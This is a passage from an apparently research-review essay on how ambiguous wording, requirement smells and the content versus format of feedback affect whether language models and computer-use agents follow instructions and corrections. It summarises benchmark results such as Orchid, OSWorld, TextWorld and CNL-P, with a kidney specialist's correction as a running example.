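The average loss across all models, tasks and types of ambiguity was 7.2 points, but GPT-4 accounts for about half of it. Without GPT-4, the average is 4.2 points. On the BigCodeBench tasks, GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points with every type of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10. GPT-4's loss is so uniform that it may have a cause other than ambiguity, such as the format of its answers. Claude 3.5's 31-point loss is also odd, because on the 164 BigCodeBench tasks that people had checked, Claude 3.5 did slightly better with syntactic ambiguity than with clear wording.

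The models recovered the intended meaning far more often than they would have by chance. With vague wording, DeepSeek-V3's score on the HumanEval+ tasks fell from 81% to about 70%. Picking at random between two readings would have lowered it to about 41%. The tasks still contained some clues. For example, the function that had to search for a "pattern" was named filter_by_substring, which suggests literal text.

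HumanEval has been public since 2021, so the models may also have done better because they had seen the original tasks in training. In the task that asks for "the product of the digits", a program passes Orchid's tests only if it returns the product of the odd digits. A model is unlikely to write that program unless it recognises the task. No model will have seen the kidney specialist's complaint about this month's potassium readings, so real corrections could be harder to interpret than Orchid's descriptions.

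### When repeated runs disagree

Yang and colleagues also measured how often a model's five programs for the same description behaved differently. The conflict rate is the share of the ten pairs of programs that gave different results on at least one test. The table shows the rates for the HumanEval+ tasks.

| Model | Clear wording | Ambiguous wording |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 24.0% | 38.6% |
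| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% |

Qwen-2.5-Coder's conflict rate almost quadrupled, although its accuracy fell by less than 10 points. For one task, GPT-4 produced up to five programs that all behaved differently. Programs by different models also disagreed more often when the wording was ambiguous (36.5% of pairs, compared with 30.6%).

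Yang and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as a sign that a request needs clarifying. This automates the check that Kamsties and colleagues favoured, which compares several people's readings. An agent could apply the specialist's correction to five copies of the blood test table and compare which rows it restored in each. This would miss a misreading that the model makes every time, and it would raise some false alarms, since GPT-4's programs conflicted in 14% of pairs even when the wording was clear.

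### Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues showed five of the models clear and ambiguous descriptions and asked them whether each was ambiguous. The models had to explain any ambiguity but did not have to write code. GPT-4 graded the answers, and in a sample of 50 its grades matched human judgement 96% of the time.

Claude 3.5 missed almost nothing. On the HumanEval+ tasks it flagged 97% of the descriptions with lexical ambiguity. But its precision, the share of flagged descriptions that really were ambiguous, was only 50.8%. Half of the descriptions in this comparison were clear, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 50%. The share of clear descriptions that Claude 3.5 flagged follows from the two figures:

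0.97 × (1 − 0.508) / 0.508 ≈ 0.94.

It therefore flagged about 94% of the clear descriptions, nearly as high a share as for the ambiguous ones. By the same calculation, GPT-4 flagged about 64% of the clear descriptions and 85% of the vague ones, so its warnings were somewhat informative. Some of the false alarms may have been justified, because the researchers had removed worked examples from the original descriptions, which can leave real doubts about what a description means.

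The graders also recorded the highest level each answer reached. The table shows two of Claude 3.5's results, and each answer appears only under its highest level.

| Highest level reached | Vague HumanEval+ descriptions | Syntactically ambiguous BigCodeBench descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed nothing | 1% | 2% |
| Said that there was an ambiguity | 29% | 73% |
| Found the ambiguous words | 8% | 8% |
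| Gave plausible readings or options for clarifying | 62% | 17% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models are consistently poor at locating ambiguity. Their low figures understate how well the models did, because they exclude answers that went further and offered plausible readings. On the BigCodeBench descriptions, though, Claude 3.5 mostly gave a general warning that would not have helped anyone fix the wording.

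These results limit how much it helps to tell an agent to stop whenever an instruction is ambiguous. An agent that behaved like Claude 3.5 would stop for almost everything, and busy users would soon dismiss its warnings. The agent would be more useful if it named two readings of the instruction that lead to different results in the table it is working on.

### Faulty requirements for four games

Orchid gives a model about one sentence to work from. Villamizar and colleagues tested longer specifications for four games, each with 14 to 25 requirements. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the requirements and a Java skeleton, which contained the names of the classes and methods but not the working code. For each game, they prepared five versions of the specification with an increasing number of requirement smells. The *Dice* versions, for example, had from 0 to 17 smells among their 25 requirements.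 Each model implemented every version five times.

The table shows the average pass rates for the clean specification and the version with the most smells. Where the rates did not decline steadily, it gives their range instead.

| Game | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| *Dice* | Between 74.4% and 80.0%, no clear trend | 88.0% → 77.6% |
| *Arkanoid* | Above 88% throughout | Above 90% throughout |
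| *Snake* | 71.4% → 67.1% | 64.3% → 52.9% |
| *Scopa* | 72.5% → 57.5%, with some ups and downs | Between 81.3% and 90.0%, no clear trend |

No correlation between smells and pass rates was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running 15 tests. The correction lowered the threshold for significance from p = 0.05 to p = 0.0033. But each correlation used only five points, one for each version of the specification. Five different values can appear in 5! = 120 orders, and only two of these are perfectly rising or perfectly falling. The smallest p-value that the exact test could give was therefore

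2 / 120 ≈ 0.0167.

DeepSeek-V3's results on *Dice* and *Snake* reached that limit, with pass rates falling at every step. No result could have passed the corrected threshold, however strong the effect. Villamizar and colleagues warn that the study had low statistical power and that the lack of significance does not show that smells are harmless.

Given clean requirements, DeepSeek-V3 met all 19 for *Arkanoid* in three of five attempts, but both models repeatedly failed some requirements for *Snake*, including some about timed events. Other failures often occurred when the models had to combine several requirements in one function. A specialist who rewrites a correction in perfect EARS sentences could still get a wrong table if the new rule has to work alongside several old ones.

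The type of smell made no consistent difference. GPT-4o's performance fell most with semantic smells on *Snake* and with syntactic smells on *Scopa*, while DeepSeek-V3's fell most with lexical smells on *Snake*.

The earlier study by Vogelsang and colleagues found a clearer pattern when GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 judged whether existing code met a requirement. GPT-4o correctly judged 98% of the requirements with syntactic smells, such as passive voice and vague pronouns, but only 83% of those with semantic smells. Llama 3.1 scored 91% and 86%. The semantic group included requirements that contradicted each other or gave conflicting numbers, which better grammar can't fix.

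When the models had to find the exact lines of code, the estimated harm from smells was about the same size as in the yes-or-no task, but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The study therefore does not rule out that smells affect line-finding.

### Why the studies found different losses

Orchid and the traceability study measure losses in different units, which accounts for much of the apparent difference between their results. Orchid found an average loss of 7.2 points when the only description a model received was ambiguous. In the traceability study, accuracy fell by about one point for every 10% of requirements with a smell. If that trend continued until every requirement had a smell, accuracy would fall by about 10 points.

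The most extreme results are harder to reconcile. GPT-4 lost about 30 points on some groups of Orchid tasks, while GPT-4o still passed more than 88% of the *Arkanoid* tests when 13 of the 19 requirements had smells. Apart from GPT-4's strangely uniform results, the most likely reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues aimed to give every description a second reading that would change the program, whereas a smell often leaves only one sensible reading. In one *Dice* requirement, "the player must decide" was changed to a passive form, but only the player could have made the decision. Another version included "one player shall be the winner" without specifying which one, but a model can guess from how games usually work that the player with the most points wins.

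The surrounding text also helped in the game studies, where the models were given the other requirements and either a code skeleton or the finished program. An Orchid description comes with little more than the function's name. The traceability task was also easier to do with unclear requirements, because a model can often identify code that implements a requirement even when the exact meaning is unclear, whereas writing the code means settling every detail.

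Correcting an AI agent resembles both kinds of test. The agent can see the table and the rows it deleted, which should help it as the skeleton helped in the games. But the specialist's message can be read in several ways that would restore different rows, just as Orchid's descriptions can be read in ways that produce different programs. Neither the game studies nor Orchid tested messages about work the model had already done.

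### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Many instructions have only one plausible meaning but omit some requirements. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that language models satisfied 41.1% of unstated requirements by default. The specialist would not think to tell the agent to leave the sodium readings alone or keep the units unchanged, but a capable agent would probably do both anyway.

A model's good guess about a missing requirement can be fragile. Prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to give worse results after a change to the model or the prompt, and accuracy sometimes dropped by more than 20%. A correction that had worked for months in a hospital could therefore stop working after the supplier updates the model. The specialist would have no reason to suspect the missing requirement, since it had never caused trouble before.

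Putting every requirement into the prompt can also make the results worse, partly because requirements can conflict, so the researchers developed prompt optimisation methods that take the requirements into account. These improved performance by an average of 4.8% over the methods they were compared with. The researchers also recommend continuing to look for missing requirements and test for them after a prompt is in use.

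### Clear instructions and feedback for computer-use agents

Computer-use agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They often succeed at a task once and then fail when they repeat it. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in web browsers, office software and operating systems. An agent that used GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

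The researchers suspected that some of the instructions were ambiguous, so that an agent could do something reasonable and still fail the benchmark's check. They tried rewriting the instructions beforehand to state what counted as success, and they also tried letting the agent fail and then explaining the problem. In the second approach, a language model played the user. It saw what the agent had done and information from the benchmark's scoring program, then gave specific feedback. The agent could retry up to five times. For comparison, the researchers also allowed five retries without specific feedback.

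The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed in all three runs. Where the agent could retry, a run counted as a success if a later attempt succeeded.

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified beforehand | Retries without specific feedback | Retries with specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 55.7 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
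| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 49.6 | 63.4 |

The experiment with specific feedback is the closest in this section to correcting an AI system. Specific feedback helped all three models more than plain retries did, with an advantage ranging from about 4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 14 for Kimi 2.5, so the agents benefited from the content of the feedback as well as from the extra attempts. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt with a clear instruction was about as good as several attempts with the original one. Kimi 2.5 gained little from clearer instructions and much more from retrying.

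Human corrections would probably help less than the simulated user's. The simulated user had the scoring information, so it could work out exactly where the agent went wrong. The kidney specialist doesn't have that information and is also unsure about some of the samples.

Unclear wording was only one cause of unreliability. Even with specific feedback, GPT-5 failed at least one of its three runs on 37% of the tasks. With the original instructions, purely cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 61.2% to 55.7%. Measures to remove randomness from the model, including setting the temperature to zero, raised the score of OpenCUA, a smaller model, from 12.5% to 18.0% but lowered Qwen-3VL-8B's from 22.2% to 16.6%.

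Some failures came from the agents' plans. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a plan based on its earlier attempts and refined it once, its score with clarified instructions rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.2%. So when an agent ignores a correction, the wording isn't necessarily at fault.

### Small changes to a clear request

A model may also respond differently to two requests that mean the same thing, even when both are clear. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine variants of each of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Three variants reworded the prompt, three added another requirement as a distraction, and three changed a detail or the task itself, such as asking for "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400".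 A model counted as reliable on a prompt only if it passed the original and all nine variants.

GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it followed all ten versions of a prompt only 78.4% of the time. On prompts about the number of words, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 88.0% when it had to follow all ten versions, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

Sensitivity to wording can't explain all of Qwen3-32B's drop. If it had an independent 83.1% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten only about 16% of the time:

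0.831¹⁰ ≈ 0.16.

The model's actual score of 40% is higher because its failures were concentrated on certain prompts. Some variants also changed the target or added a requirement, so the model could fail because the new task was harder.

Dong and colleagues separated the effect of the variants from ordinary randomness by running four models ten times on the unchanged prompts.

| Model | Correct on the original prompt | Correct in all ten runs of the same prompt | Correct on all ten versions |
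|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Varying the prompts hurt the performance of all four models more than repeating them did. Rewording alone did little harm to strong models' performance. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rewordings 90.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the original and the three versions with an added requirement.

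In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 short questions that required answers of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and varied only the wording of the length requirement. The table shows how often two of the newest models in the study gave an answer of exactly the right length. N is the number of words.

| Wording | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
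| Answer using exactly N words | 82.3% | 62.7% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 79.0% | 43.0% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 35.7% | 56.7% |
| Use no word count except N | 24.0% | 32.3% |

The last two results come from separate rounds of testing. In those rounds, the plain instruction in the top row scored 80.7% both times for Claude Opus 4.8, and 58.3% and 63.7% for GPT-5.5. In one case, GPT-5.5 was asked for the chemical symbol of gold in exactly five words and wrote "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." When the instruction was "Use no word count except 5", it failed, writing only "Au".

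Ambiguity doesn't explain these differences. Five people judged what the sentences required, and for every wording they saw, at least 90% of their judgements were that the answer must have exactly N words. All five always read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" that way, yet it lowered the average score of 11 models from 49.2% to 36.9%. So a correction can be clear to people and still work badly.

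Experts often phrase corrections as prohibitions, as the specialist did with "Don't throw out the high potassiums". For the two models in the table, a plain "do not" worked about as well as a positive instruction. More roundabout negatives were riskier, but not always worse. When the task was to produce data in JSON, a strict format, GPT-4o mini succeeded 7% of the time with a positive instruction and 55% with one that began with "avoid". Counting words exactly is an unusual task, so the word-counting results are weak evidence of how the same phrases would affect a request to restore rows in a table.

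### Whether stronger models cope better

Newer models are generally better at following an instruction when its wording varies. In tests by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5 passed all ten versions of a prompt 78.4% of the time, compared with 27.9% for GPT-3.5. Size is not the only reason for such gains, since Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0% and the older Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 57.1%. Letting models reason for longer usually helped too, although it made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

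The improvement is uneven. Across the first six wordings Zhan and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 4.8's best and worst scores were only 4 points apart, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's scores ranged from 4.7% to 54.7%. But Claude Opus 4.8's score fell 57 points with the wording "Use no word count except N". GPT-5.5 might have done better in normal use, because the researchers had turned its reasoning off. They tested both models in June 2026, and later models may no longer have trouble with these phrases.

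The evidence on truly ambiguous requests is older and less clear. Yang and colleagues report that ambiguity harmed highly advanced models most, but this finding rests largely on GPT-4, which dates from March 2023 and is the oldest of the six models tested. DeepSeek-R1, the newest and the only one they classed as a reasoning model, lost the least on the HumanEval+ tasks, an average of 2.8 points. But on the largest group of BigCodeBench tasks, it lost 4.2 points, more than Claude 3.5 or Qwen-2.5-Coder.

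Improvements in models should help most when the context contains the answer. A model with more medical knowledge is more likely to correctly keep a high potassium reading from a dialysis patient. But the specialist never decided what to do with the haemolysed samples, so even a better model could not infer that decision from the message.

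## Whether format or content makes a correction work

A correction can be "structured" in two senses. It may contain particular pieces of information, such as where the fault is, what is wrong and what to do instead. It may also follow a particular syntax, such as a template or a set of named fields. The two often go together because a form prompts people for details. So when a form works better than a free-form message, the reason may be the extra information rather than the format.

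The table shows four ways the kidney specialist could have objected to the deleted potassium readings.

| | Prose | Named fields |
|---|---|---|
| Little information | "The potassium readings are wrong." | Data: potassium readings. Problem: wrong. |
| More information | "You deleted the potassium readings above 7.0. Put back the ones from dialysis patients, unless the sample looks haemolysed." | Data: potassium readings above 7.0. Problem: deleted. Action: put back. Patients: on dialysis. Exception: sample looks haemolysed. |

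The entries in each row contain the same information, so comparing them tests syntax. Comparing the entries in a column tests content.

### Fifty text games

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) made both comparisons with TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. Each of their 50 games had three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. A language model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a separate program, the validator, carried out the plan in the game. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and wrote another, with up to four attempts in total. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which specialises in programming, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

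In one game, the plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The table shows a shortened version of each kind of feedback for this failure. Commands are numbered from zero, so "command 1" is the second command.

| Kind of feedback | Feedback on the failed plan |
|---|---|
| Raw error | "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." |
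| Location and observed value, in named fields | Label: invalid action. Location: command 1. Observed: open chest. |
| Alternatives added, in prose | The fault was at command 1. The validator observed "open chest" and expected one of 12 commands, including "take spork from type 4 chest". |
| Alternatives added, in named fields | Label: invalid action. Location: command 1. Expected: the same 12 commands. Observed: open chest. |

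After receiving the alternatives in named fields, the model planned to go east, examine the chest and take the spork from it, which won the game.

The next table shows how many of the 50 games each model won. Some wins came on the first attempt, before the model received any feedback, so the table also lists later wins separately.

| Kind of feedback | Qwen: all wins | Qwen: wins after feedback | Llama: all wins | Llama: wins after feedback |
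|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 14 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Location and observed value | 18 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Alternatives added, in prose | 35 | 26 | 29 | 23 |
| Alternatives added, in named fields | 36 | 27 | 29 | 22 |

Prose that included the alternatives raised both models' success rates by 42 percentage points compared with the raw error. Moving the same information from prose into named fields gave Qwen one more win and Llama none. With only 50 games, this doesn't prove that format has no effect. The 95% confidence intervals for the change run from −8 to +12 percentage points for Qwen and from −12 to +12 for Llama. But any effect of the fields was much smaller than the effect of the alternatives.

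The fields for location and observed value made little difference, probably because they contained almost nothing new. The raw error already gave the number of the failed command, and every retry included the rejected plan, so the model could look up the command. Comparing these fields with the raw error is therefore close to another test of syntax. Qwen won four more games with the fields, but three of the four extra wins came on the first attempt.

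Named fields did save some attempts. Qwen used 130 attempts when the alternatives were in fields and 147 when they were in prose, and Llama used 149 and 161 respectively. Ray and Goyal also point out that fields make it easier for other software to log a failure and send it to the right place.

More attempts didn't make up for missing information. On 15 of the games, Qwen won 4 with the raw error, whether it had four, six or eight attempts. With the alternatives in named fields, it won 11, 11 and 12. Giving the alternatives also helped when Qwen's output was partly random. In 60 runs of 20 games, it won 17 times with the raw error, 41 times with the prose alternatives and 44 times with the fields.

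### What the list of alternatives gave away

The list of valid commands came close to giving the models the answer. In the spork game, it included the winning command. Since every game needed only two steps, a model that had completed one of them could often win by picking the right item from the list. The list also nearly eliminated invalid commands. With the raw error, 35 of Qwen's 50 games ended on an invalid command, but with the prose alternatives only 2 did. Qwen still lost 15 games with the prose alternatives, so most of those losses had another cause.

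An expert can seldom provide such a list. The kidney specialist could name some acceptable actions, such as restoring a reading or flagging it, but not every acceptable version of the table. Ray and Goyal recommend that a validator report only the information it has when it cannot list the alternatives, and this is reasonable advice for people too.

The test of syntax also has some flaws. The named fields came with a fixed label for the type of failure and different surrounding text, so Ray and Goyal call the comparison "not a pure punctuation-only contrast". The first prompt included the name of the feedback method, which might have affected the first attempts. Both models are small by current standards. A program wrote all the feedback, so none of it was vague, mistaken or incomplete, as a person's might be.

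A correction also depends on someone noticing the fault. Ray and Goyal gave Qwen 15 programming tasks, with one visible test for each and a larger set of hidden tests. Qwen's programs passed all the visible tests on the first attempt, so the validator never sent any feedback. One program failed a hidden test, and no choice of format could have helped fix it.

### From "this is wrong" to "here is the fix"

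People's corrections range from a bare complaint to a complete solution. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much different levels of detail help. They started with answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. Another model planted errors in the answers and wrote feedback at three levels of detail. In one example, it removed a condition from a database command, so that the command would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones.

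Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the faulty answers. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

All the feedback was in prose, so its content explains the differences in improvement. Qwen3-8B improved about half as much with a description of the problem as with the full solution, and about a third as much when told only that something was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash found most of the errors without feedback, so it had less to gain.

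Pointing out the location of the fault achieved almost nothing in the text games, partly because even the raw error identified the failed command. In these results, the comparison was with no feedback at all. The tasks also differ. A capable model that learns that a database command deletes too many users can usually work out the missing condition, but it can't deduce that a chest in a game is already open or which commands the game will accept. The most useful information in a correction is whatever the model can't find or work out for itself. In the potassium example, the agent may already know that dialysis patients can have high readings, but it has no way to know which samples made the specialist suspicious.

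Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are less reliable because a language model decided whether each problem was fixed, and in a sample of the real conversations its decisions matched a person's only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors. The researchers also kept only feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question, which excluded personal preferences such as a request to make a recipe vegan.

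A test of different correction formats could go wrong if it uses a model to judge the results. When the researchers asked a strong model to choose the better of two answers, it often chose the one written without feedback. Even for planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with feedback, the judge chose the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. For the real conversations, the figure was 34%. The judge tended to favour improvements in style. A hospital that used one model to check whether another had followed the specialist's correction could therefore reject the better table.

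### Good feedback that models fail to use

Even an accurate explanation of a fault may not be enough for a model to correct it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, the mistake was explained by GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from its explanations, so the feedback was closer to pointing out the error than to supplying the fix.

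With better explanations, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the 30 competition math problems in AIME 2024, which was 26.7 points, or eight problems, more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But progress usually slowed after two to four rounds. On the same problems, even the best models finished 15 to 25% below the accuracy that the researchers estimated they would have reached by using all the feedback.

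Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that remained after ten rounds. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the strongest model they tested, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to Claude's failure to use the feedback, depending on the task, and up to 31% to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's classifications in a sample.

It is not always clear, though, whether a model failed to use feedback or the feedback was poor. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat when asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback was a long paragraph about considering the crop that first triggered the revolution, with no plain statement that wheat was wrong, and the model chose wheat again. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance to feedback, but a student might well have done the same, and "It isn't wheat" would have been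 a much better correction.

Models did sometimes repeat their earlier answers. On multiple-choice questions, they often kept returning to the same one or two options instead of trying each in turn. The researchers tried making the models generate 25 answers and discarding any they had already given, which helped but did not close the gap. They found no clear link between the repetition and the models' confidence, how familiar the subject was or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain it.

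The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better. The experiment still gives experts a reason to state the fix when they know it. The specialist's "Don't throw out the high potassiums" has an advantage over a subtle explanation of potassium levels because it at least rules out what the agent did.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

An AI agent uses tools by writing calls, which are short commands with details such as a file name. When a call fails, the software around the agent normally adds the call and its error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this made small models more likely to repeat the failed call.

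To measure the effect, Gumaan compared the probability of a failed call before and after it appeared in the transcript. Let *a* be the call, *C* the transcript before it, *o* the error message and π the model's probability of writing a given text. The corrective gain is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o).

If the error message works as intended, G is positive, because the model becomes less likely to repeat the call. In a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars, G was negative for all six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The average was −1.03 per token, so the odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of about

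e^1.03 ≈ 2.8.

When Gumaan considered only four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. The probability of repeating the call still rose, and the presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the total effect. Making the error message shorter or more detailed had no measurable effect on repetition, even when the longer version named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call again inside the message roughly doubled the probability of repeating it. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

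Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, attempt 24 office tasks under different arrangements.

| What happened after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Call and error stayed in the transcript | 42% | 31% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A description of the failure replaced the call | 33% | 16% |
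| Call and error disappeared from the transcript | 33% | 80% |
| Call and error stayed, but software blocked exact repeats | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failure from the transcript produced the most repetition. The model always chose the most probable token, so it wrote the same call when given the same transcript again. Instructing the model not to repeat calls had no clear effect on repetition, but the model solved more tasks with that instruction, for reasons Gumaan could not identify.

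Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. In one task, the model had to save a converted distance to a file and made the same faulty call five times in a row. When software blocked exact repeats, the model repeated the call with pieces of the error message added to the end.

Quoting an agent's mistake in a correction adds another copy of it to the transcript. If larger models behaved like these small ones, the specialist would do better to describe the faulty rule than to quote it, and then write out the correct rule. Quoting shows exactly which line is wrong, but a line number could do that without repeating the text.

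This advice may not matter for the models that most people now use. The effect was weaker in larger models of the same family, and Gumaan tested nothing above 1.7 billion parameters. A line fitted to the six results would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against trusting that estimate, because leaving out one model can move it to between 20 and 79 billion. In the text games, every retry contained the rejected plan, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B still won 70% of the games once it had the alternatives, so at that size a copy of the mistake evidently didn't prevent good feedback from working.

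### A grammar for prompts

The case for syntax rests partly on what other software can do with it. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering*, designed CNL-P, a controlled natural language for writing prompts. Its grammar divides a prompt into labelled sections for the agent's role, its constraints, types of data, variables and the steps of its work. Part of the potassium correction might look like this in CNL-P:

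```
[DEFINE_CONSTRAINTS:]
DialysisReadings: Keep potassium readings above 7.0 from dialysis patients
[END_CONSTRAINTS]
[DEFINE_TYPES:]
Action = ["keep", "flag", "delete"]
[END_TYPES]
```

If a later step used the action "retain", a program could report an error, because "retain" is not in the list. But it could not check whether the rule about dialysis patients was medically sensible, because the format allows any text after the colon.

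Xing and colleagues rate CNL-P at 5 for expressiveness and 3 for precision on Kuhn's PENS scales. No language in Kuhn's survey had both scores, and the rating seems generous because CNL-P's expressiveness comes from the free text inside its sections, which is as open to misreading as any other English. The checking software needs a language model to analyse the section that describes the agent's steps.

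A converter based on a language model turns ordinary prompts into CNL-P. The researchers converted 93 prompts from a popular online collection into CNL-P and into two simpler templates, RISEN and RODES. GPT-4o scored all the results, and four people with programming experience and two without rated a sample of 30 prompts in each format. CNL-P did best for modularity, ease of modification and rigour of process. The two non-programmers found its structure visually clear but rated it lower for readability because they needed time to understand its types and variables.

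These ratings show how people and GPT-4o rated the prompts, but some of the conversions changed the meaning. One original prompt included an instruction for a fitness assistant to share only safe and verified health tips. The CNL-P version put that instruction under the label "FORBID", which, read literally, means the assistant must not limit itself to such tips. In another prompt, a user asked for help creating an outdoor seating area, and the converter turned the request into a command to display that sentence on the screen. The conversion also left the sections for constraints, inputs and outputs empty, which showed that the original lacked this information but did not supply it.

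### Whether the CNL-P tests isolate syntax

Xing and colleagues tested whether CNL-P affects accuracy, using five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and six tasks, such as answering legal questions and solving probability problems. Each model answered 50 questions per task with each format and received no explanation of CNL-P. Accuracy was about the same with CNL-P as with ordinary prompts.

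This is the closest CNL-P comes to a test of syntax alone, because the converter is told not to add details. As in the text games, the models understood the strict format but weren't noticeably more accurate with it. The experiment doesn't support the claim in Xing and colleagues' abstract that CNL-P "enhances the quality of LLM responses". However, the tasks were self-contained questions with standard answers, so they gave CNL-P little chance to prevent misunderstandings caused by ambiguous wording.

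CNL-P's best result came from its checker, which correctly identified and explained the errors in all 47 test cases the researchers prepared, covering 14 error types. GPT-4o got 36 right (76.6%) and sometimes reported errors that did not exist. In one case, a user's region was "JP" but the service accepted only five other countries. The checker caught the mismatch, while GPT-4o missed it in repeated tests.

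That comparison measures whether software can find faults before a model acts, so it provides little evidence about how well models follow instructions in CNL-P. The checker also had an advantage because its designers had written rules for these types of error. It could reject "JP" only because someone had supplied a list of accepted countries, which is extra content. The benefit came from both syntax and content, since the list defined what was valid and the fixed format let a program find the value and check it against the list.

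A program could check potassium limits in the same way. If a form had separate fields for the limit and the unit, and the hospital required mmol/L, the program could reject a limit in mg/dL. It would not detect that the specialist had forgotten patients with failing kidneys who are not yet on dialysis.

### Four versions of a maths tutor

*FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025) offers some evidence that the arrangement of instructions can matter. FASTRIC is a method for describing a conversation as states and the events that move the system between them. Jin used it to write four versions of the instructions for a kindergarten maths tutor. The tutor had to ask whether the child wanted easy or hard problems, set one problem, mark the answer and ask whether the child wanted "MORE" or a "CHANGE" of difficulty.

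Each of three models ran every version 20 times through a 21-turn script. The score was the number of turns before the first mistake, divided by 21, so a perfect run scored 1. The table shows the average scores.

| Version | Main features | DeepSeek-V3.2 | ChatGPT-5 | Phi4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, general description | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 2 | Numbered steps and fixed phrases for marking answers | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
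| 3 | Separate sections for easy and hard problems | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 4 | Orders to wait, emphasised words and a list of critical rules | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.75 |

Jin concludes that the best level of formality depends on the model. But the versions also differed in content. Version 1 never told the tutor to mark the child's answers, although the scoring required it. The tutor also had to repeat the valid options after the script's unclear replies, "yes" and "what", but only version 4 had a rule for this.

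That extra rule may also explain ChatGPT-5's collapse. It defined an invalid command as anything other than "MORE" or "CHANGE", and ChatGPT-5 sometimes rejected "more" because it was in lower case. Version 3 used the same capital letters without a rule about invalid commands, and ChatGPT-5 scored 0.90 with it. The scoring magnified the problem. The child first says "more" on turn 6, so a tutor that rejects it on turn 7 scores only

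6 / 21 ≈ 0.29,

even if it would have handled the rest of the conversation perfectly.

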